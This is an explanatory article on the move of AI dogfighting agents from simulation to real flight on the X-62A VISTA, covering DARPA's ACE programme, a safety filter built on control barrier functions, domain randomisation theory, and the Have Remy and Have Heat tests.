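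These answers are fair as long as the claims stay modest, but some claims did not. Seven months later, Javorsek (2021) presented the contest in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* as proof that AI outperforms humans in aspects of air combat, and called it "not debatable" that unaided pilots will lose to opponents with AI assistance. The contest supports the first claim for aiming and aircraft handling under its own rules. It did not test the second, because no aircraft had to find an enemy with real sensors or hit one with a real weapon.

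### From the simulator to the air

Both leading teams planned to remove the artificial conditions gradually. Darcey wanted to put Falco in a small, cheap drone with a wingspan of two or three feet, expecting to crash several. The drone would carry no radar and receive the position of a virtual opponent, so the first flights would test only whether the policy could control a real aircraft. More realistic observations would come later. This order separates errors in the dynamics from errors in the observations, making failures easier to diagnose.

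Lockheed planned to add imperfect information, other types of aircraft and domain randomisation. Darcey expected trouble when Falco had to work with people. In a two-against-two fight, it might depend on its wingman making a head-on pass that no human pilot would make, and it would respond badly when the wingman didn't.

Javorsek planned to move from simulation to small commercial drones, then to an L-39 jet trainer and finally to an F-16. In 2020, Javorsek said that putting even a finished system into a combat fighter would take about ten years. Experimental flights came much sooner, and a modified F-16 flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

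## Dogfights in a real F-16: the X-62A flights of 2022 to 2024

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that included the AlphaDogfight Trials, first put learned agents in control of a full-size fighter, the X-62A, in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. A year later, engineers used it to test a safety filter, software that alters a pilot's or a policy's commands when they would break a set limit. The agents flew safely under close supervision, but officials have released almost nothing about how well they fought or how much their performance dropped between the simulator and real flight.

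| | December 2022 | September 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who flew the X-62A | Learned agents | Learned agents | A human pilot, with the safety filter |
| Opponent | Simulated | Real F-16 with a human pilot | None |
| Source of the opponent's position | Simulation | Data from the opponent, not sensors | – |
| Weapons | Simulated | Simulated | None |

DARPA started ACE in 2019. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) gives the aim as "trusted, scalable, human-level, AI-driven autonomy for air combat", with dogfighting as the test problem. The pilot was meant to leave close combat to the software and manage the wider battle, which works only if the pilot trusts the software. Researchers at the University of Iowa looked for signs of that trust by fitting jet trainers with sensors that measure pilots' physiological responses. In Defense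 One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, says an agent deserves trust if it achieves the aim of the fight while obeying the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn.

DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said this saved a year or more. DARPA could skip the stage because the Air Force already owned a fighter designed for testing unproven control software.

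### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Since the 1990s it has served as a flying simulator. Its computers calculate how another aircraft, such as a business jet, would respond to the pilot's controls, and move the F-16's control surfaces to produce the same response. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory spent about $15 million on modernising it.

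The upgrade added the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which connects outside software to the jet. SACS sends an agent the aircraft's state and turns the agent's outputs into flight control commands. Lockheed Martin built SACS as an open interface so that agents from different developers can run on the same aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built the AlphaDogfight simulator, added a further layer that supplied the simulated weapons, training rules and safety monitoring, and kept the pilots and ground team informed of what the agent was doing.

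During the ACE flights the X-62A, itself an F-16, simulated the handling of an F-16. Individual F-16s handle slightly differently, and Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, explained that flying a simulated version removes those differences. It also makes the move out of the simulator easier, because engineers, who usually try to make the simulator behave more like the aircraft, could also make the aircraft behave more like a model. An agent that flies well on the X-62A might therefore do worse on an ordinary F-16.

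The agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025). Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes that designers made the F-16 unstable to improve its manoeuvrability, so a pilot in effect sends requests to a flight computer that keeps the jet under control. The computer did the same for the agents.

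The agents still received the opponent's state directly as data and did not have to find the other aircraft with radar or cameras. Search puts that state at fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors could produce megabits of data every second. The agents flying the real aircraft therefore had the same advantage of perfect information as Falco.

A specially trained F-16 instructor sits in the back seat and can switch off the experimental software at any moment, which returns the jet to its normal flight controls. In late 2022 only three people were qualified for this job. The person in the front seat loads agents from a tablet and selects the next test.

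According to The Air Current, the jet also has a safety system, dating from the 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. The engineers left this system unchanged when they added the learned agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said every test counted as low risk because of the system, meaning it was no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16.

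### From software to hardware

Before an agent could fly, it went through tests that added parts of the real system in stages. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the agent, the aircraft and the opponent are all programs. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the agent runs on the real onboard computers in a simulated world. This can reveal late commands or numerical differences between processors, like those that changed the outcome of Lockheed's simulated fights. The X-62A can act as its own ground simulator, so engineers could test a change on the parked aircraft.

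Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*) that agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but under rules that did not stop them from overloading the airframe. The teams added structural limits before the first flight, which made the problem harder, so the earlier wins are weak evidence of how well the agents that flew could fight.

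Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), a case study by one of its engineers, describes how the company prepared its agents. In 2021, Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Shield AI says its agents trained around the clock against an evolving league of opponents and fought millions of simulated dogfights a day. Before an agent could qualify for flight, the company expected it to destroy its opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and to be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. The company also assessed how smoothly the agent moved the controls, how efficiently it used g-forces and how accurately it aimed.

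Both thresholds apply to simulator scores. An agent that escaped every time without firing a shot would meet the defensive one. Shield AI does not name the opponents these percentages were measured against or give the agents' scores in flight.

Search writes that ACE teams often needed months just to learn the programme's software, and that training could take years. One team, from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was unusually fast. It joined in 2022 and had a new type of neural network flying the jet within six months. Search adds that the schedule often forced teams to give up exploring other algorithms.

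### December 2022: a real aircraft against simulated opponents

On 9 December 2022 an Air Force pilot handed control of the X-62A to an agent over the Mojave Desert. Less than two hours later the jet took off again to test a different agent. Three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) and one laboratory (APL) flew agents for ACE. Their agents fought computer-generated opponents within visual range, from various starting positions and with simulated weapons.

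The Air Force Research Laboratory used the same aircraft for a separate programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). AACO's agents practised basic flying and navigation, and fought one-on-one engagements beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. Engineers could swap the two programmes' software in minutes, so both sometimes flew within hours of each other. The laboratory counted 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December, while AACO's manager told Breaking Defense that there were about eight ACE sorties and six AACO sorties. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* puts the total at more than 17 flying hours.

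These were live and constructive tests, meaning they combined a real vehicle with computer-generated forces. If an agent meets the same simulated opponent on the ground and in the air, a difference in its results probably comes from the aircraft, the timing of commands or the measurements of the jet's own motion. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not describe or quantify.

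The AACO fights left out more of the real problem because they used no real sensors or missiles, which matter most at long range. The flights showed that an agent could fly the manoeuvres in a real jet and stay inside the permitted airspace, but could not show whether its tactics would work.

### September 2023: a crewed opponent

After more test flights in April 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks that September flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first within-visual-range combat tests in the air between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person.

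The testers increased the difficulty in steps. The agents first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally met the other aircraft nose to nose. Some engagements started with one side already at a disadvantage. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, but does not say whether this was the speed of one jet or the closing speed of the two. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound, but a closing speed seems more likely because each aircraft would need to fly at only about 600 miles per hour. At that closing speed, two jets 2,000 feet apart and flying straight at each other would collide in 1.1 seconds.

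Two pilots were on board the X-62A throughout. They monitored the systems and switched between agents, but Defense News reports that they never had to take over. Valpiani said in a DARPA video that the agents did not break any of the training rules, whereas both the agent and the human pilot routinely ignored such rules in the AlphaDogfight match. A simulator could not have provided the X-62A result, because a crewed opponent reacts in ways that nobody programmed and a mistake could have killed people.

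Defense News reported that the X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that all 21 took place before the dogfights. Either way, the evidence comes from a few dozen hours of flying at most, while a single agent trained on years of simulated flight.

On 2 May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while an agent flew against a crewed F-16, reaching more than 550 miles per hour and pulling 5 g. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, reports that there had been only about two dozen similar flights since the previous September. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, but that humans would always oversee their use. His flight offered little evidence about how well the software would make that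 decision, because the agent did not have to find or identify its target and firing had no real consequences.

### Flying, correcting and flying again

The teams changed the agents throughout the tests. After a flight, engineers fed the recorded data back into the simulator, retrained the agents there and loaded new versions onto the jet. The Washington Times (2024), drawing on DARPA's video, reports that engineers retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. The AACO team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

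Valpiani said that engineers uploaded software while the jet was waiting to take off, and that the crew switched between versions of the same agent in the air between practice fights. Switching in flight let the crew compare versions in similar weather and against the same opponent, which is hard to arrange on different days.

Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This total is not a measure of how much retraining the policies needed, because APL, which coordinated the changes, lists control laws, network settings, test points and other onboard software alongside the agents. Moving a policy into a real aircraft therefore also took a great deal of conventional engineering. The independent safety trips made this pace possible, because a faulty update could spoil a test without endangering the jet.

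Shield AI reports that in early flights, test pilots noticed its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, which made the engagements hard to manage. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target, and the engineers built this constraint into the agent's training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately at the next tests, but it gives no measurements.

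The company does not explain where the habit came from. An agent trained under conditions like those of the AlphaDogfight Trials, where closer shots did more damage and collisions carried no penalty, would have gained little by slowing down. A person found the fault by watching how the agent flew. An agent with this fault could still have passed the 90 per cent threshold, because a kill counts even if the agent rushes at the target.

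Shield AI also lists limits that end a practice fight when crossed, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet between aircraft. Its stated aim is "near-zero safety violations", which is weaker than a guarantee. Training can make a policy unlikely to cross a limit, but a neural network may still do so in situations that were rare in training.

### Control barrier functions

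A safety filter checks commands during the flight, so it does not depend on what the policy has learned. Many such filters use a control barrier function, written h, which measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The function h is a control barrier function only if the aircraft always has an available command that meets the condition. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as the aircraft nears the limit, and not at all at the limit.

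An altitude floor is the simplest example. If H is the altitude and H_min the floor, then h = H − H_min. Suppose α(h) = 0.1 × h, with time in seconds, and the floor is 18,700 feet. At 20,700 feet the margin is 2,000 feet, so the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 19,200 feet the margin is 500 feet, so it may descend at up to 50 feet per second. An aircraft that starts with a margin of 2,000 feet and always descends as fast as the filter allows has a margin of 2,000 × e^(−0.1t) feet after t seconds. The margin is 736 feet after 10 seconds and 100 feet after 30, and it never reaches zero. The pilots' advice to Shield AI has a similar form, with distance to the target in place of altitude.

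A standard filter passes along any command that satisfies the condition and replaces any other command with the nearest one that does, so the policy or pilot keeps as much control as possible.

The example assumes that the aircraft can change its rate of descent at once, which no aircraft can do. Suppose it is descending at 300 feet per second and can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 3 g, or about 97 feet per second squared. It needs roughly 300²/(2 × 97), or about 465 feet, to level off. At 600 feet per second it needs four times that distance. An aircraft can therefore be above the floor and already unable to avoid going through it, so a usable safety function must account for its motion as well as its height.

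Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this by predicting an escape. Their software, Guardrails, uses a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate what would happen if it began a backup manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The software finds the smallest margin along the predicted path and also checks that the aircraft would complete the turn. The lower of the two results, m, is positive only if the escape would work. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

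command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β × m)

If m is negative, λ stays at 1. The constant β sets how close to the limit the system begins to intervene. With an illustrative β of 0.002 per foot, λ is about 0.02 at a margin of 2,000 feet, so the pilot has almost full control. λ rises to 0.5 at about 350 feet and 1 at the limit. If the pilot asks for 0.5 g when λ is 0.5 and the backup turn requires 2 g, the aircraft receives a command for 1.25 g.

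With blending, the onboard computer doesn't have to search for the nearest safe command, which requires a lot of computation when the aircraft model is detailed. Blending also feels smoother than a safety trip, which takes control away completely and interrupts the test.

### The safety filter in flight

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a range of 0.2 to 4 g and a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace. In one test, the pilot descended towards the geofence so that the aircraft would reach the fence and the floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the jet away from the boundary and raised its nose.

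The aircraft always stayed inside the altitude limits and the geofence, but it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced the g-limits by restricting the commanded g-force, on the assumption that the aircraft would settle at the commanded value without overshooting. The real control system behaved in a more complicated way and did overshoot. The mathematical guarantee held only for a model that differed from the real aircraft in this respect. A filter can therefore have its own sim-to-real gap, which engineers can cover by setting the limits slightly tighter than necessary.

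When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and filter. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the filter more authority, but they chose to leave the pilot more control. The filter also began to act quite far above the altitude floor, which protects the aircraft but takes away some freedom to manoeuvre that could decide the outcome of a dogfight.

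Guardrails can also supervise an AI agent, but these flights did not test it with one. A pilot who deliberately pushes against the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty agent, but not an equivalent one. An agent can change its commands many times a second, which might make the bouncing worse. If it trained without the filter, it would also face a distribution shift, because the aircraft would not respond to its commands near the limits as it had in training. Guardrails did not yet cover collisions with other aircraft, the most obvious danger in a dogfight. Work on such limits has continued, and EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* mentions tests of enhanced safety rules for autonomous aircraft on the X-62A in April 2026.

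### The missing comparison

Hefron said in December 2022, and again in April 2024 according to Defense One, that the simulator and the aircraft gave different results. Shield AI writes that the two environments "do not match one-to-one", and an AACO official described checking the difference as a critical reason to fly the agents. But ACE does not appear to have published any comparison of simulated and flown performance, so the public does not know the size of the sim-to-real gap in these dogfights.

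Measuring it would have been difficult anyway, because that takes two scores of the same policy, and the teams kept correcting their policies between sorties to improve them. Each version flew only a limited number of fights, against pilots who could learn from one fight to the next. If an agent had won nine of ten flown engagements, its true win rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent, so ten fights would hardly show whether it still met Shield AI's threshold.

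Officials also declined to say who won the September 2023 dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that the question missed the purpose of the tests, which was to show that agents could fly safely in this setting. That fairly describes the programme, but it leaves claims about combat skill without public evidence. Copp writes that some versions were already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat, but gives no figures.

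The safety result is better supported, but it comes from a closely supervised aircraft. Valpiani acknowledged that there was no established way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A avoided this problem by carrying an independent safety system and a pilot who could take over, but an uncrewed combat drone would have no pilot on board.

Search points out that the X-62A tests also left out real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. The programme depended on one hand-built aircraft, tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists, while the Air Force was planning more than 1,000 autonomous drones. To test agents on more aircraft, the Air Force and DARPA began converting ordinary F-16s under ACE. DARPA (2026) reported in July 2026 that an agent was flying one of them.

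## Missile evasion and infrared intercepts on the X-62A: randomised training and live sensors

In 2025 and 2026 the X-62A flew agents built by Lockheed Martin in two projects that dealt with different causes of the sim-to-real gap. Have Remy tested agents that had learned to evade missiles in simplified simulations whose settings kept changing. In Have Heat, which finished in April 2026, an agent used a real infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. Most of the public evidence about both projects comes from statements by the people and organisations that ran them.

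| | Have Remy (2025) | Have Heat (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Evade a missile | Intercept an aircraft |
| Threat or target | Simulated missile | Real T-38 jet trainer |
| Source of information about it | Simulation | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |
| Flying | About six flights, over 100 test points | Eight flights, 27 intercepts |
| Published success rate | None | None |

### Domain randomisation

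The Have Remy agents trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters so that a policy works across a range of conditions. The parameters might include an aircraft's mass, the delay before a command takes effect, the noise in a sensor or the agility of a missile. The simulator draws new values at the start of each episode and usually keeps them until it ends. The policy does not normally receive these values, so it must learn behaviour that works without them.

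Let w stand for one set of parameter values, p for the distribution they come from, and J_w(policy) for the policy's average return in a simulator with those values. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest J_w at the designers' best guess of w. Domain randomisation looks for the policy that maximises

average of J_w(policy), with w drawn from p

To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent under missile attack decides only how many seconds before impact to start turning. If it turns too late, the missile hits and the agent scores 0. If it turns in time, it scores 100, minus 10 for each second earlier than necessary, because an early turn gives the missile time to correct its course. Its designers estimate that the turn must start 4 seconds before impact, but a more agile missile would require 5 seconds and a less agile one only 3.

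| Turn begins | Missile requires 3 s | Missile requires 4 s | Missile requires 5 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s before impact | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 4 s before impact | 90 | 100 | 0 | 63 |
| 5 s before impact | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

A policy trained only on the 4-second missile turns at 4 seconds and scores 100 in its simulator. A policy trained on all three missiles, with equal chances of meeting each, turns at 5 seconds. If the real missile requires a turn at 5 seconds, the first policy scores 0 and the randomised one scores 100. If it requires a turn at 4 seconds, as the designers estimated, the randomised policy scores 90, 10 points less than the first.

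The training range can be too narrow. If the real missile requires 6 seconds, it hits both aircraft. The range can also be too wide. If training includes every whole number from 1 to 9 seconds, turning at 9 seconds gives the best average score but scores only 50 against the 4-second missile.

### The same trade-off in real flight

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured these drawbacks on small racing quadcopters. They estimated each drone's thrust, drag and motor response from flight data, then multiplied each value by a random factor during training. With 10 per cent randomisation, the factor lay between 0.9 and 1.1. Each policy flew three 12-second runs around a figure-eight course, and the team repeated every run in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The table gives average scores for the smaller of their two drones.

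| Randomisation | Score in simulator | Score in flight | Gap | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 8.1 | 72.8 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 18.3 | 38 to 39 |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 14.1 | 35 to 36 |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 7.0 | 37 |

The policy trained without randomisation had the best score in simulation but failed almost immediately in flight. Among the others, those trained with more randomisation had a smaller gap between simulated and flight scores, but they also scored lower in flight. A team that chose a policy by the gap alone would therefore not have picked the best one to fly.

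Ferede and colleagues also trained a policy on parameter ranges wide enough to cover both drones, one of which had about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of the other. The policy flew both, but scored only 49.3 on the smaller one. All these flights used an external camera system to locate the drone, so they tested randomised dynamics but not the effects of poor sensing.

### Choosing the ranges

Designers often pick a broad range that looks reasonable for each parameter and treat every value in it as equally likely. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study an alternative that uses recordings from the real system to find the parameter distribution under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. Training then draws from that distribution.

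They prove that the distribution converges on the true values as the recordings accumulate. The proof assumes that the real system matches one of the possible simulators, that the simulators can produce every recorded event, and that the recordings contain enough information to tell the simulators apart. The last condition is hard to meet for a fighter, because hours of gentle flying reveal little about how the aircraft behaves in a 6 g turn.

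The ranges should also shrink as engineers learn more. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) work out how quickly the ranges can shrink for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus noise. They draw parameters evenly from a confidence region around the best estimate. The width of that region is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of experiments, so running four times as many experiments halves the ranges.

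With plenty of data, this method and a controller designed for the single best estimate both improve as quickly as any method can. A controller designed for the worst case in the region can work with less data but tends to be too cautious. The mathematics does not apply directly to a fighter near its limits, because its behaviour there is far from linear.

### When randomisation closes the gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that randomised training can succeed without any real data. By "gap" they mean the shortfall in the real world between the best possible policy and the randomised one, rather than J_sim − J_real. In their basic case there are M simulators, and training draws each one equally often. They assume that:

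- one of the simulators matches the real world exactly;
- training finds the policy with the best average return;
- the policy can remember what has happened so far in the episode;
- in every simulator, it is possible to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the result is

gap ≤ constant × D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

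The highest possible return grows in proportion to the episode length H, while the bound on the shortfall grows slightly faster than the square root of H. In an episode 100 times longer, the total shortfall can be a little over 10 times larger, or about a tenth as much per step. If every pair of simulators also differs clearly in at least one situation, the bound grows even more slowly.

The proof depends on the policy having memory. Such a policy could experiment at the start of an episode, rule out the simulators that do not fit what it observes, and then fly the best policy for the one that remains. Suppose this strategy falls short of the best possible return by at most C in any simulator. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. No shortfall can be negative, so its shortfall in the real world cannot exceed the total across all M simulators,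 which is at most M × C. In the missile example, an agent that could judge the missile's agility from its first movements would score 100 every time instead of 90 on average.

Memory does not always help. Ferede and colleagues gave their networks recent states, recent actions and even the true parameter values, and found no clear improvement in simulation. They had not expected this and suggest longer training might change the result.

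When parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many simulators, so the bound can't use M. It depends instead on how often training draws a simulator close to the real world. Wide ranges make such draws rare. If ten parameters are each drawn from a uniform range and the designers double every range, the share of simulators close to the real one falls by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the main part of the bound rises by the same factor.

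The fourth assumption fails for missile evasion because a destroyed aircraft cannot return to any earlier state. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the shortfall can be on the order of H, so a policy can lose a fixed share of the possible return however long the episode lasts. The theorem suits tasks in which a policy can make a mistake, learn from it and carry on.

The first assumption can also fail, because randomisation covers only what the designers thought to vary. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained their interceptor drone with up to 30 per cent randomisation, and an early version of the policy took the time since the engagement began as an input. In test flights the network ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the elapsed time soon exceeded any value from training. The policy then behaved unpredictably, which varying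 the drone's mass or thrust in training could not have prevented.

### Why a good average may be unsafe

Averaging can hide rare disasters. Suppose that in the missile example only 5 per cent of simulated missiles require 5 seconds, and the rest divide equally between 3 and 4. Turning at 4 seconds now averages 90.25 and turning at 5 seconds averages 85.75. Training therefore favours turning at 4 seconds, even though every missile that requires 5 seconds will then hit the aircraft.

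As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, address this by keeping safety separate from the reward. The policy must hold the expected total of a safety cost, such as collisions, below a fixed limit. During training they increase that cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree:

training cost = simulated cost + λ × disagreement

To measure disagreement, they give several simulators the same state and action and calculate the variance of the next states. The constant λ sets how cautious the policy should be. The added penalty steers the policy away from situations where the simulators are unreliable, but it may also rule out some safe situations.

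They prove that the policy will stay within the limit in the real world if the added cost is at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. It did so in tests on two kinds of real robot. But disagreement reveals only errors that differ between simulators. If all the simulators contain the same mistaken model of how a missile steers, their predictions will agree and the added cost will be small.

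### Have Remy: from dozens of agents to five

Throughout 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked on Have Remy with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. The name comes from the rat in the film *Ratatouille*, who secretly controls a chef's movements, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). The students defined a scenario in which a surface-to-air missile attacks the aircraft, and helped shape the agents' training.

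According to Aerospace America, which gives the fullest account of the tests, Lockheed developed dozens of agents and trained them in deliberately simplified and randomised evasion scenarios. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the team hoped the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the variations the agents had trained on, which is the theorem's first assumption.

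Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training involved billions of simulated missions. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, graphics processors could run that many overnight. If each mission lasted 30 seconds, a billion would amount to about 950 years of flying.

The best agents then moved from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation. A simple simulator can run enough episodes for learning, while a detailed one is usually slower but can expose errors the simple one missed. Moving agents to a second simulator also counters the simulation optimisation bias, because it tests the top scorer among dozens of agents more fairly, as long as the two simulators do not share the same errors.

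*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) gives figures for moving a policy that steers a quadcopter around obstacles from its training simulator to a more detailed one. A measure of how well the drone kept to its intended velocity differed by only 13.2 per cent between the two. But the average depth of the drone's worst intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and one reached 97.1 millimetres. The move exposed a safety problem that barely showed up in the velocity score. Designers could correct it by making the obstacles slightly larger in training.

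The policy then flew 10 of the 100 test cases on a real quadcopter and entered no obstacles. This is weak evidence of safety, since a policy that failed in a quarter of flights would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without a failure.

In the last simulated stage of Have Remy, the students sat in the cockpit of a high-fidelity F-16 simulator and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres the students expected to see in flight. At least five agents then flew on the X-62A, over half a dozen flights in autumn 2025.

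### The flights and the negative-g turn

After the crew took off and started a test, the agent flew the real aircraft against a simulated missile until the aircraft escaped, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin counts over 100 test points, or roughly 17 per flight. Autonomy Global reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g while staying above a minimum speed.

The missile warning was simulated, so no sensor had to detect a missile, although Defense One writes that the onboard AI detected it. The published accounts describe only manoeuvres. The Aviationist notes that real missile evasion also involves decoys such as flares, and electronic jamming of the missile and its radar.

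Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that the agents mostly behaved as expected. For example, they would roll the aircraft upside down and pull, or weave from side to side. Sometimes they did things a fighter pilot would not recognise as missile evasion.

Wang described one such case. A pilot normally turns left by banking left and pulling, so that the wings' lift points partly to the left. The agent instead banked right and pushed, which reversed the lift so that it pointed left and down. The jet turned left, but the crew floated out of their seats and the manoeuvre ended in a dive.

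None of the participants has explained publicly why the agent did this. The tactic may be sound, because gravity and the reversed lift both pull the aircraft downwards and change its path quickly. It may also exploit a weakness in the simulated missile used in training. The flight could not rule this out, because its missile was also simulated and could have had the same weakness.

The manoeuvre also shows how a safety filter can restrict tactics. Under the g-limits used in its 2024 tests, the Guardrails filter would have acted to prevent both the negative-g turn and the agents' hardest pulls.

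### Transfer, not survival

Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed manager, told Aerospace America that the project tested whether the training method let agents carry their behaviour from the simulator to the aircraft, and all three said that it did. They stressed that the project did not judge the agents by whether they avoided every missile. In some scenarios escape was impossible.

By this standard, an agent that loses to a missile in the simulator and loses in the same way in the air has transferred perfectly. This is a reasonable test of a training method, but it doesn't show whether the agents would save an aircraft from a real missile. The positive verdict also comes from people who worked on the project, one of them employed by the company that built the agents.

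Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force appears to have published a technical report with figures on how closely flight matched simulation, how often the agents survived or how often they exceeded a safety limit. There is also no published comparison with agents trained without randomisation, so outsiders cannot tell how much randomisation contributed.

According to The Aviationist, Lockheed's statement doesn't make clear whether the project repeated a cycle of training and flying or went through the stages once. But Autonomy Global, reporting on a briefing by Skunk Works head OJ Sanchez, writes that engineers updated the software almost overnight after each batch of flights and flew it again the next day. The later flights may therefore have tested randomised training combined with corrections from real flight data.

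### Comparing flight with simulation

The students also tested new monitoring software that, according to Lockheed Martin, measures how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the real world. The company has not published the method. A basic version would record the aircraft's state at the start of a test, run the same agent in the simulator from that state, and measure how far the flown path diverges from the simulated one. Engineers could use a large difference to find where the simulator is wrong, and a crew could treat it as a warning that the agent has left familiar conditions.

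Lockheed's engineers also recreated in simulation what an agent had done in flight, so they could find the cause of a problem and test a correction within hours.

An agent can fail even after its real flight path has matched the simulated one. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), quadcopters flew through a series of narrow gaps, tilting by almost 70 degrees. Some policies that completed the course in simulation failed at the second or third gap on the real drone, even though its measured states after the first gap did not differ significantly from the simulated ones. One proposed explanation is that the policy's internal memory of earlier observations had diverged from its memory in simulation, which a monitor comparing only positions and speeds would not have detected.

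Unexplained behaviour can also transfer faithfully from simulation to flight. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor drone swings its rudder continuously from side to side, both in the simulator and in the air. The team suspected that the policy was weaving to estimate its target's range. But when they gave it a perfect camera in simulation, the weaving continued even though the error in the target's estimated position fell almost to zero. The team still does not know why the policy weaves, and comparing flight with simulation would not flag the behaviour because it occurs in both.

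### Have Heat: a real target and a real sensor

In the 2023 dogfights, the agents received their opponent's position as data. Hefron, ACE's manager, explained in TWZ's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* that pods on both jets exchanged this information over a data link, and that it was noisier than in a simulator.

Have Heat replaced the data link with Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared search and track sensor that crewed fighters already carry. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the pod tracked a live T-38 by its heat and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. The agents came from Supermassive, the system that had produced those for Have Remy. Integration and ground testing took three months.

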